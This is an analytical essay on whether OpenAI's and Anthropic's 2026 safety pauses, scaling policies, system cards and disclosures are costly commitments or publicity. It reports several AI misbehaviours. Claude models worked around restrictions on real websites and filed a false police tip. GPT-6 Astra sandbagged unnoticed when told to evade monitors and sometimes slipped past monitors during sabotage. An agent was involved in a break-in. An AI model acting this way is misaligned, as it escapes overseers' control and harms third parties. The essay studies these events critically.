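*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reports that about 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's staff and 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's signed the open letter. These percentages probably understate support among researchers, because the staff totals include everyone who lists the company as their employer on LinkedIn, even people in sales and administration.

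If the first pauses began immediately after the accident, the letter cannot have caused them, but it may have influenced what followed. OpenAI said in August that it was "pacing" its development, a word the signatories had used. Several people who had led safety work had also left the company. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety organisation, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.

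Employees are an important audience because they can see much of the work that is hidden from the public. A company that wants to keep them has to do more than publish reassuring posts. They have inside knowledge, like the nuclear executives who knew one another's inspection grades, but an AI researcher who leaves has much less power than the nuclear industry's insurer did.

Governments could also restrict the release and use of models. Nolan reports that officials had already made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI could expect similar restrictions on Astra if it could not show that the model was safe.

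There is less evidence that existing safety laws required the pauses. In May, OpenAI (2026) had explained how its practices complied with California's and the European Union's rules, and said that some of those practices went further than the law required. The dispute over its legal disclosures is more about what the company tells the public than about whether it had to stop training.

### What customers and the public wanted

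Customers gave OpenAI mixed incentives. A business would not want a supplier whose models break into other companies, but it also would not want to wait for a better model or have its work interrupted. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. No published evidence shows that customers threatened to leave after the accident.

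The influence of public opinion is easier to see in OpenAI's political proposals than in its security work. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules that would apply only to the few companies with the most capable systems. He argued that technical leadership would matter little if people and institutions did not trust AI enough to adopt it.

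The company also endorsed four California bills that day, including some it had previously declined to support. It attributed the change to the recent jump in AI's capabilities. The post's title suggests that politics mattered too, since legislators are more likely to act while voters are worried.

The accident and Astra's test results therefore best explain the security work. Employees and officials gave OpenAI reasons to do more of it and to talk about it. Fear probably had the most influence on the calls for legislation, but even there its effect is hard to isolate, because the same accident alarmed the public and showed OpenAI's managers that their controls were inadequate.

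### Were the pauses publicity?

Few critics have openly accused OpenAI of pausing for publicity, although there were reasons to suspect it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave the news of Astra's delay to a journalist first. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position benefits from looking responsible.

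In April, before the accident, critics called OpenAI's public proposals on the economic effects of AI a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026).

Most doubts about the pauses concerned their substance. Forlini wrote in August that the new controls were hard to judge because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the accident. She also pointed out that product work and other research continued. Freedman thought OpenAI's effort was legitimate but said its duration would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause as a possible example for the future.

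OpenAI has responded to suspicion by saying that the pauses hurt the company. It said in August that the new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Outsiders can confirm only part of this. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the accident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but nobody outside the company knows the total.

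The delay to Astra was modest. OpenAI released the model to its first users on 3 September, 27 days after saying that Astra might have reached the Critical level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large training run ten days after announcing that it was on hold. Short pauses can still be useful if engineers fix something during them, as OpenAI's apparently did, but they are weaker evidence that the company would accept a long delay.

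OpenAI initially kept the September pause secret, which is evidence that it wasn't seeking publicity, since a company that stopped training to impress people would normally tell them at the time. OpenAI still benefited from the eventual disclosure, because it used the pause to support its case for shared limits.

### Limits that would bind every company

On 23 November Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their main proposal is to limit how smart AI becomes relative to people (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). The limits would loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each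 threshold.

Altman and Brockman said that common standards would stop more cautious companies from falling behind. Economists call this kind of problem a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that a pause costs a company 3 units in lost business, and that the lower risk of a disaster is worth 2 units to that company and 2 to its only rival:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | +1 | −1 |
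| Company continues | +2 | 0 |

The figures are the company's payoffs. The company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, and the same is true for the rival. Without an agreement, both continue and gain nothing, although each would gain 1 if both paused.

OpenAI nevertheless paused alone in August. In the example, pausing alone makes sense once a pause is worth more than 3 units to the company, and the accident may well have pushed the value above that by making another accident seem more likely and more damaging. A company that has not had an accident, or that expects a pause to last for years, has less reason to stop alone. OpenAI also benefits from any rule that slows its rivals, but such a rule can still be effective.

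Shared limits require a measurement that all the companies accept. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to each successive piece of a text before seeing it. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower perplexity.

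A model's perplexity score depends on which text the developer chooses and how the model divides it into pieces, so equally capable models can get different scores. Pachocki conceded that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some of the improvement that comes from letting a model reason before it answers. OpenAI published its own scores but calculated them from its internal code, which outsiders cannot examine. A limit based on perplexity would therefore require companies to let someone test their models on the same text, and the proposal did not explain who would run the tests or how anyone would enforce the limit.

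## Anthropic's warnings about its own product

On the day Altman and Brockman published their proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had been warning about AI for years, published an essay that also called for limits on the pace of AI development. Anthropic helps create public fear by telling people that products like its own could cause a catastrophe, and then offers its safety work as part of the answer, whereas nuclear utilities and chemical companies mostly tried to calm fears that accidents had created.

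### Warnings that also sell

In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei warned that AI could help people make biological weapons, escape human control and eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, called it partly "a novella-length marketing message", but did not accuse Amodei of insincerity. Kahn explained that Anthropic's focus on safety appeals to big companies because much of the work against catastrophic risks also makes its models more reliable. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, effort on one of these tasks makes the other easier.

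Airlines once kept even mountains out of their advertisements, whereas Anthropic's television advertisement, "There's hope in hard questions", opens on a burning house, according to Gioino. It then shows facial recognition software scanning a crowd, a person sleeping on a city street and rows of tombstones, while a voice asks questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire.

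A warning is easy to issue and does not make a model safer. Whether Anthropic's warnings are more than publicity depends largely on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework that sets out what the company will do about the dangers it describes.

### The promise to pause

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to stop building stronger models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not keep up with the safeguards they required. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, the company called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In its announcement, it also told customers that the policy would not disrupt its products, and compared the policy to the tests that cars and aircraft undergo before sale.

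The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is very different:

| | September 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to delay | Whenever its models outrun the required safeguards | When it clearly leads with a "highly capable" model, or when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short |
| How rivals' models count | Danger from a rival's model does not excuse danger from Anthropic's | Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the risk from others, if its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, approve |
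| Safeguards for future models | Required controls for each safety level | A strong argument that the model is safe, with no fixed list of controls |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's help with research roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

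Anthropic's changelog and its update page, Anthropic (2026), give reasons for most of the changes:

| Date | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided now triggers more tests instead of stricter safeguards | At the level first chosen, this ability did not need stricter safeguards |
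| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and attackers are more likely to get past its filters |
| February 2026 | Conditional promises replace the general promise to pause | One company cannot make the industry safe alone |
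| April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may pause even when no rule requires it | Readers had found the text unclear |
| May 2026 | A new definition of the danger from novel chemical and biological weapons | The old one did not match the threat closely enough |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees, instead of all ordinary staff, see complete risk reports | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

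Each reason is plausible on its own, but most of the changes loosened a rule. Anthropic relaxed the security requirement in the same month it first had to meet it.

The February 2026 rewrite mattered most. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests had often failed to establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had acted slowly. It also feared that it could not meet the requirements for later levels on its own. The research organisation RAND, for example, had described its strictest security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

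In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. An Anthropic employee had expected such complaints. In the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the same day as the new policy, the employee wrote that the company had always been free to revise its policy. The employee conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. In the comments on the essay, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

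Under Anthropic's new promises, neither condition for a delay applies if the company is in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when a promise would be most useful. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its leaders.

The promise to match careful competitors could still help. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company that keeps such a promise gives up the extra unit it could gain by continuing while its rival pauses. If its rival does the same, both do better than if neither pauses. But each needs convincing evidence of what the other is doing. Visible safety measures may therefore help companies cooperate even if the measures do not reassure the public.

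### The dispute of August 2026

The investor Gavin Baker argued that warnings like Amodei's feed the public backlash against AI. Amodei replied to critics in a post on X on 15 August and denied that he or any other AI leader was the main cause. He blamed "a crisis of trust" going back decades, in which ordinary people suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

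Amodei thought that only "actually curing cancer" would win back trust, and that an upbeat advertising campaign would not, because most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also argued that honesty about risks was no worse for public trust than ignoring them, and possibly better.

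Ten days later, in Fortune, Gioino argued that a company that names a danger becomes associated with it. She cited the linguist George Lakoff's point that people told not to think of an elephant have to picture one. But she thought engineers, safety researchers, corporate buyers and investors took the warnings as a sign of diligence.

Both sides have some evidence. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it, so repeated warnings from a prominent executive could too. But the public has other reasons to dislike AI. In one Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77 per cent of respondents worried that data centres would raise their electricity bills, a concern unrelated to warnings about extinction.

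Gioino's claim about the speaker is harder to assess, because the polls she cites are about AI and businesses in general. If she is right, people who have heard Anthropic's warnings should trust it less than they trust a rival that gives no such warnings. A randomised survey could test this by showing some people the advertisement and then asking everyone how much they trust several AI companies.

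Her comparison with Pan Am is also imperfect. Pan Am advertised its security to passengers as thorough, and after the Lockerbie bombing those advertisements made it look dishonest. Anthropic tells people that serious dangers remain, so if Claude caused a disaster, the company could instead look reckless for having built something it had called dangerous.

### A resignation that 100 million people may have seen

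In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in its first two days. View counts include repeat visits, so the number of people who saw each post was probably smaller.

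Coxon's argument was not new, but the audience had changed. By September 2026 most Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, and the Hugging Face break-in was recent news. Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible as people keep hearing it, so more of them repeat it. This can happen with true or false claims.

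A related process, an information cascade, can affect even people who reason carefully. Suppose that each person has private evidence about a claim that is right 60 per cent of the time, and that everyone starts undecided. Two people endorse the claim, each because of their own evidence. A third person, whose evidence points the other way, would calculate the odds that the claim is true as

(0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4) × (0.4/0.6) = 1.5

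The third person should therefore endorse it too. Later people learn nothing from that endorsement, because the third person would have given it regardless of their own evidence. A million endorsements may then contain little more information than the first two.

Statements from people who knew Anthropic's work from the inside are better evidence for Coxon's account than the view count. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic safety research team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". They may share assumptions with Coxon, so their agreement is not fully independent.

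Their support is hard to explain as marketing. A company might gain from calling AI dangerous and itself the careful developer, but it gains much less when its own researchers say it has no plan. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly, so it accepted some risk of such embarrassment.

### What Anthropic changed in the autumn

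In his first essay on slowing AI development, published that autumn, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that these evaluators have since started work. On 19 October, Anthropic also announced that it would produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

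On 9 October, between these announcements, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

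In July, one model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

Cutting off the internet is a hidden measure that probably prevents almost all such accidents during tests. It also makes the tests less realistic, so researchers may miss behaviour that appears only on real websites. The delay is more troubling than the tip itself, because Anthropic had warned for years that AI could escape human control, yet took about two months to notice and report what one of its own models had done. OpenAI had a similar gap in its monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in.

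On 6 October Anthropic completed an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. The project was not a response to Coxon, since Anthropic had set the goal in February, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-assisted research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on the progress it expected, not on observations of current models. Now that it has met the threshold, Anthropic needs better security, complete records of AI development and, in most cases, outside review, but it has to delay only under the two conditions in the current policy.

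Anthropic still announced a delay on 30 November. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it would last at least six weeks, to give the company time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Amodei said no accident had prompted the decision.

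Nolan writes that Anthropic delayed training, whereas Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delayed release. The difference matters because delaying a release mainly protects people outside the company, while delaying training also postpones any danger inside it.

Some of these steps may have come sooner because of Coxon's post, the disclosure, the government's interest in embedded evaluators, or the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. But none of this had changed the text of the Responsible Scaling Policy by 2 December, when the July version was still the latest on the company's website (Anthropic, 2026).

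### Marketing or a costly commitment?

Both claims could be true, because a warning can win customers and also commit a company to expensive work. The question is whether Anthropic does anything costly that it would not do for commercial reasons alone.

The best evidence that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy affects the company's behavior comes from the policy's early years. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop its biological weapons filters, which slowed its models and annoyed biologists. In 2024 the company also admitted to small breaches of its own rules, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. A company that kept the policy only for show would have had little reason to check whether it was complying. But Anthropic is the only source for both claims, and admitting a three-day delay carries little risk.

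The February rewrite suggests the opposite. Anthropic kept the rules it could manage to follow, but replaced its general promise to pause before the harder requirements had taken effect. Less than nine months later, it decided that it had met the threshold for AI-assisted research. Nobody can say whether the old policy would have forced a pause in November, because the company had also changed its thresholds and safeguards. According to the employee's essay, earlier versions of the policy also included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

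Anthropic has also proposed stricter legal requirements than it has set for itself. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, while Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. The gap doesn't prove bad faith, since a company that waited longer alone could fall behind, but it limits what Anthropic's example can prove.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent after it announced the November delay. If investors reward delays, a delay may cost Anthropic nothing overall, and the company would have a commercial reason to announce one. A single day's trading is weak evidence, though. Rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and investors may also have welcomed the prospect of laws that would restrain its rivals. Barnett and King used 92 accidents to measure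 how investors reacted to accidents in the chemical industry. A similar study of AI companies would compare many delays, including ones that became public only later.

Internal training schedules and budgets written before each announcement would be better evidence, because they would show whether safety work changed the plan or filled time that engineers needed anyway. Records of lost sales would also help. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "given up revenue" at many points, and independent figures could show how much. It would be especially useful to know whether the company has ever made an expensive safety decision without announcing it.

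Outsiders have begun to get some of this access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied confidential information about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it showed some independence from the company by publishing its view that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

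The public cannot check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The November delay may soon provide a harder test of whether Anthropic's warnings are marketing. Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. A long extension while a competitor pulled ahead would be hard to explain as marketing. Resuming on schedule would prove little either way, because Anthropic might have finished the work.

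## What company disclosures show about where safety effort goes

Most of what outsiders know about safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the companies themselves, which choose how much to reveal. They now publish a great deal. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for its newest models ran to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside reader's review. These documents show which harms a company is willing to report on, but they are much weaker evidence of where its money, staff and computing power go.

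### What California makes companies publish

A safety framework sets a company's general rules, and a system card reports one model's test results and safeguards. Companies began publishing both voluntarily. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required much of the same information.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places the heaviest duties on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Each company must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including the company's danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards but must then follow them. For each new model, it must also publish a summary, which can be part of a system card,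 describing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control. Such incidents resemble the hazards that people dread most. A chatbot's contribution to a hundred separate suicides would not meet the definition, because the deaths would not come from one incident.

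Some of the most useful information stays confidential. Every three months, companies normally send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A loss of control generally counts only if someone dies or is hurt, though a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring can count without any injury. The public cannot obtain these reports through California's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public and allowed fines of up to $10 million, but amendments removed the publication requirement and cut the maximum fine to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

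INPO's secret reports came from inspectors who had visited the reactors, whereas California's officials receive summaries that the companies write about themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and relies on government to check their claims. It adds that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models.

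### Which harms get tests and numbers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, covers four kinds of risk in very different depth:

| Risk | Levels of capability | How developed the approach is |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | OpenAI calls the thresholds measurable |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Biology has priority, and OpenAI is still working out scenarios for nuclear and radiological weapons |
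| Loss of control | Three | "Exploratory", except for AI that improves itself |
| Harmful manipulation, such as election interference | None | "Exploratory", and OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it |

Ease of measurement probably explains some of the difference. A tester can check whether a model has found a real flaw in a program, but an influence operation may show up only across thousands of conversations. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that measurable risks will attract more effort, and the framework fits that prediction. But the framework would look the same if OpenAI were working just as hard on manipulation and had not yet found a good test.

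OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains figures on many everyday harms that SB 53 does not cover. One group of tests covers how the model responds to users under 18 on subjects such as eating disorders, emotional reliance and dangerous challenges. Another covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of a model that reads it. In an internal test, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of such attacks, up from 96.23 per cent. An outside company, Gray Swan, also tested the model's resistance to these attacks.

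The card also includes a worrying result. OpenAI monitors a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, and Astra was harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. A company that wanted its system card only for publicity would have had good reason to leave this result out.

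Many of the tests in Astra's card use deliberately difficult prompts and run without the surrounding safeguards. They are useful for comparing one model with the next, but they cannot measure how often users are harmed or how much harm the filters prevent. The card describes the computing power needed to monitor the released model as "significant" but gives no figure, although OpenAI had put it at about 20 per cent for its internal work.

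Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, also lists biology and cybersecurity as fields in which Fable, the version for general use, has extra restrictions. The company's June card credits the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, with contributing to one of its tests on chemical and biological weapons.

Google DeepMind has gone further than OpenAI on manipulation. Its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro describes tests for manipulation, as well as for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and misalignment.

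All three companies therefore report in detail on weapons and cyberattacks, and less consistently on other risks. These priorities match those of governments and specialists better than those of the public, who gave more weight to surveillance, jobs and children in the surveys described earlier. OpenAI's tests for teenagers address the concern about children, but a developer cannot test a model for job losses before release.

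### The missing loss-of-control assessments

On 14 September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026), the complaint compared OpenAI's new framework with its system cards. The framework said OpenAI would assess models on the four kinds of risk and assign each a tier from one to three, but OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. One of the missing assessments was for loss of control, a danger that the Hugging Face break-in had just made widely known.

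OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices met particular legal requirements. The Midas Project pointed out that the older framework does not assess loss of control.

The wording of the newer framework partly excuses the omission for manipulation. OpenAI promises there to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and defines none for manipulation, so it could hardly have published one. The omission is harder to excuse for loss of control, because OpenAI says in the framework that it estimates the likelihood and severity of that harm, and SB 53 requires companies to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

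Astra's card reports many tests of whether the model stays within its instructions, so OpenAI had not ignored the danger, but readers cannot tell what OpenAI concluded from the tests. A model reaches tier two if it handles complex projects about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when told to, so its tier is not obvious.

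No court has ruled on the complaint. Only California's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Fortune reports that The Midas Project made a similar complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February and that OpenAI disputed it. The Midas Project has also argued that SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok 4.5, may have broken the same law by failing to publish required information, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

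Publishing the tiers would have taken little effort, and OpenAI would have done it if it had cared only about appearances. Instead, by September it was paying for extensive monitoring that outsiders could not inspect. OpenAI may have omitted the tiers through carelessness or to avoid putting an awkward conclusion in writing. The Midas Project could find the gap only because OpenAI had published a promise against which its later conduct could be checked.

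### Scores for openness and safety

Two indices compare companies more systematically. In one, Stanford researchers score the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, on how much they disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), came out in December 2025. It covered 13 companies, seven of which submitted reports on their own models. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

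Companies averaged 41 out of 100 on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, down from 58 a year earlier but slightly above the 37 of 2023. The researchers had added new indicators and made several old ones stricter, so the fall does not prove that companies became more secretive. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concluded that openness depended mainly on how much each company chose to prioritise it, not on incentives common to the industry. The companies' scores should have been more alike if public dread were pushing the whole industry towards openness. The report also found that the 13 companies shared almost nothing about the environmental and social effects of their models, although many people worry about data centres and jobs. These findings predate the alarm of September 2026, which may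 have changed companies' incentives.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades safety more broadly. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They relied on public documents and on companies' answers to a survey. Each expert decided how much weight to give the evidence, and the Institute averaged their grades. The four companies with the highest overall grades did as follows:

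| Area (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms (9) | B− | C | C | D− |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B− | C+ | C | C− |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | C− | D+ |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B− | B− | D+ |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ |

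The three leaders did best at sharing information and worst at preparing for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. This pattern is consistent with companies putting visible work first. But publishing documents is also much easier than learning to control a system smarter than its makers, so a company that spent everything on the harder problem might still get a D.

Both indices reward what companies publish, so a developer that says nothing about its excellent security will score badly, and one with a detailed policy may score well even if its staff ignore it. The Stanford index is meant to measure openness, so this is a flaw only if readers mistake its scores for safety grades. The Future of Life Institute wants to measure safety, and its survey lets companies describe unpublished work, but the experts still have to rely largely on the companies' word. The Institute warns that stated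 commitments are an unreliable guide to practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. These scores measure what companies promise, so a company that does more than it promises would be safer than its score suggests.

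The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had replaced it. A pledge to pause is one of the easiest safety measures for the public to understand, and these companies retreated from it when many Americans already expected AI to do more harm than good. Public worry evidently did not stop them, though it may have made other companies reluctant to go as far.

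### Counts of safety papers

Companies' research papers also show what they work on. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by approach and considered whether reputation, regulation or potential product improvements gave companies reason to pursue each one.

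They found few or no papers on three approaches that they did not expect to become much more attractive to companies later: building deliberately misaligned models to study them, making interactions among many AI systems safe, and designing systems to be safe from the start. Reputation was only one of the incentives they considered, so the gaps are not evidence that companies prefer visible work in particular.

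*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) provides a larger count, covering January 2020 to March 2025. It classed 255 of 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI (20 per cent) as work on safety and reliability, compared with 438 of 3,140 (14 per cent) from the academic institutions in the study. In their safety papers, the companies concentrated on testing and aligning models. They published much less on risks that appear after release, and very little on the safety of agents, the kind of system that caused OpenAI's worst known accident a year later.

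An even larger study, *Whose Safety?* (2026), examines the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, partly to determine whether safety research mentions harm to people. But its totals cover the whole field, so they cannot show any individual company's priorities.

The shortage of papers on agents may reflect real neglect, and OpenAI's inadequate monitoring before July 2026 makes that more plausible. But Delaney and colleagues counted only published research, and companies have reasons not to publish some of their work. Delaney and colleagues note that publishing results can help competitors. A paper explaining how a company protects its model weights could also help thieves.

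Papers are a poor measure of effort, because one paper may describe a month's work or several years'. Anthropic needed a large team and constant computing power for its filters against biological weapons, and described the design in two main papers. The company's decision to cut off live internet access during evaluations may have prevented many accidents without resulting in a paper.

### The computing power OpenAI promised

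In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to study "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work, and it aimed to solve the main technical difficulties within four years. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike would lead the team.

The promise was less generous than it may have sounded, because it did not grow with the company. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and 1,000 by the end of the four years, the team's 20 units would then be 2 per cent of the total. OpenAI also did not publish how much it had secured or how it would spread the team's share over the four years, so outsiders could not tell in any given month whether it was keeping the promise.

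Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that its members had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Later that month, Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more processors, even though the team was using far less than the promised 20 per cent.

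The people who spoke to Fortune were anonymous, and OpenAI has never released figures that could confirm or refute their account. Leike's public statement supports their claim of a shortage but doesn't show how large it was. OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, so it can no longer argue that most of the computing power would come later in the four years.

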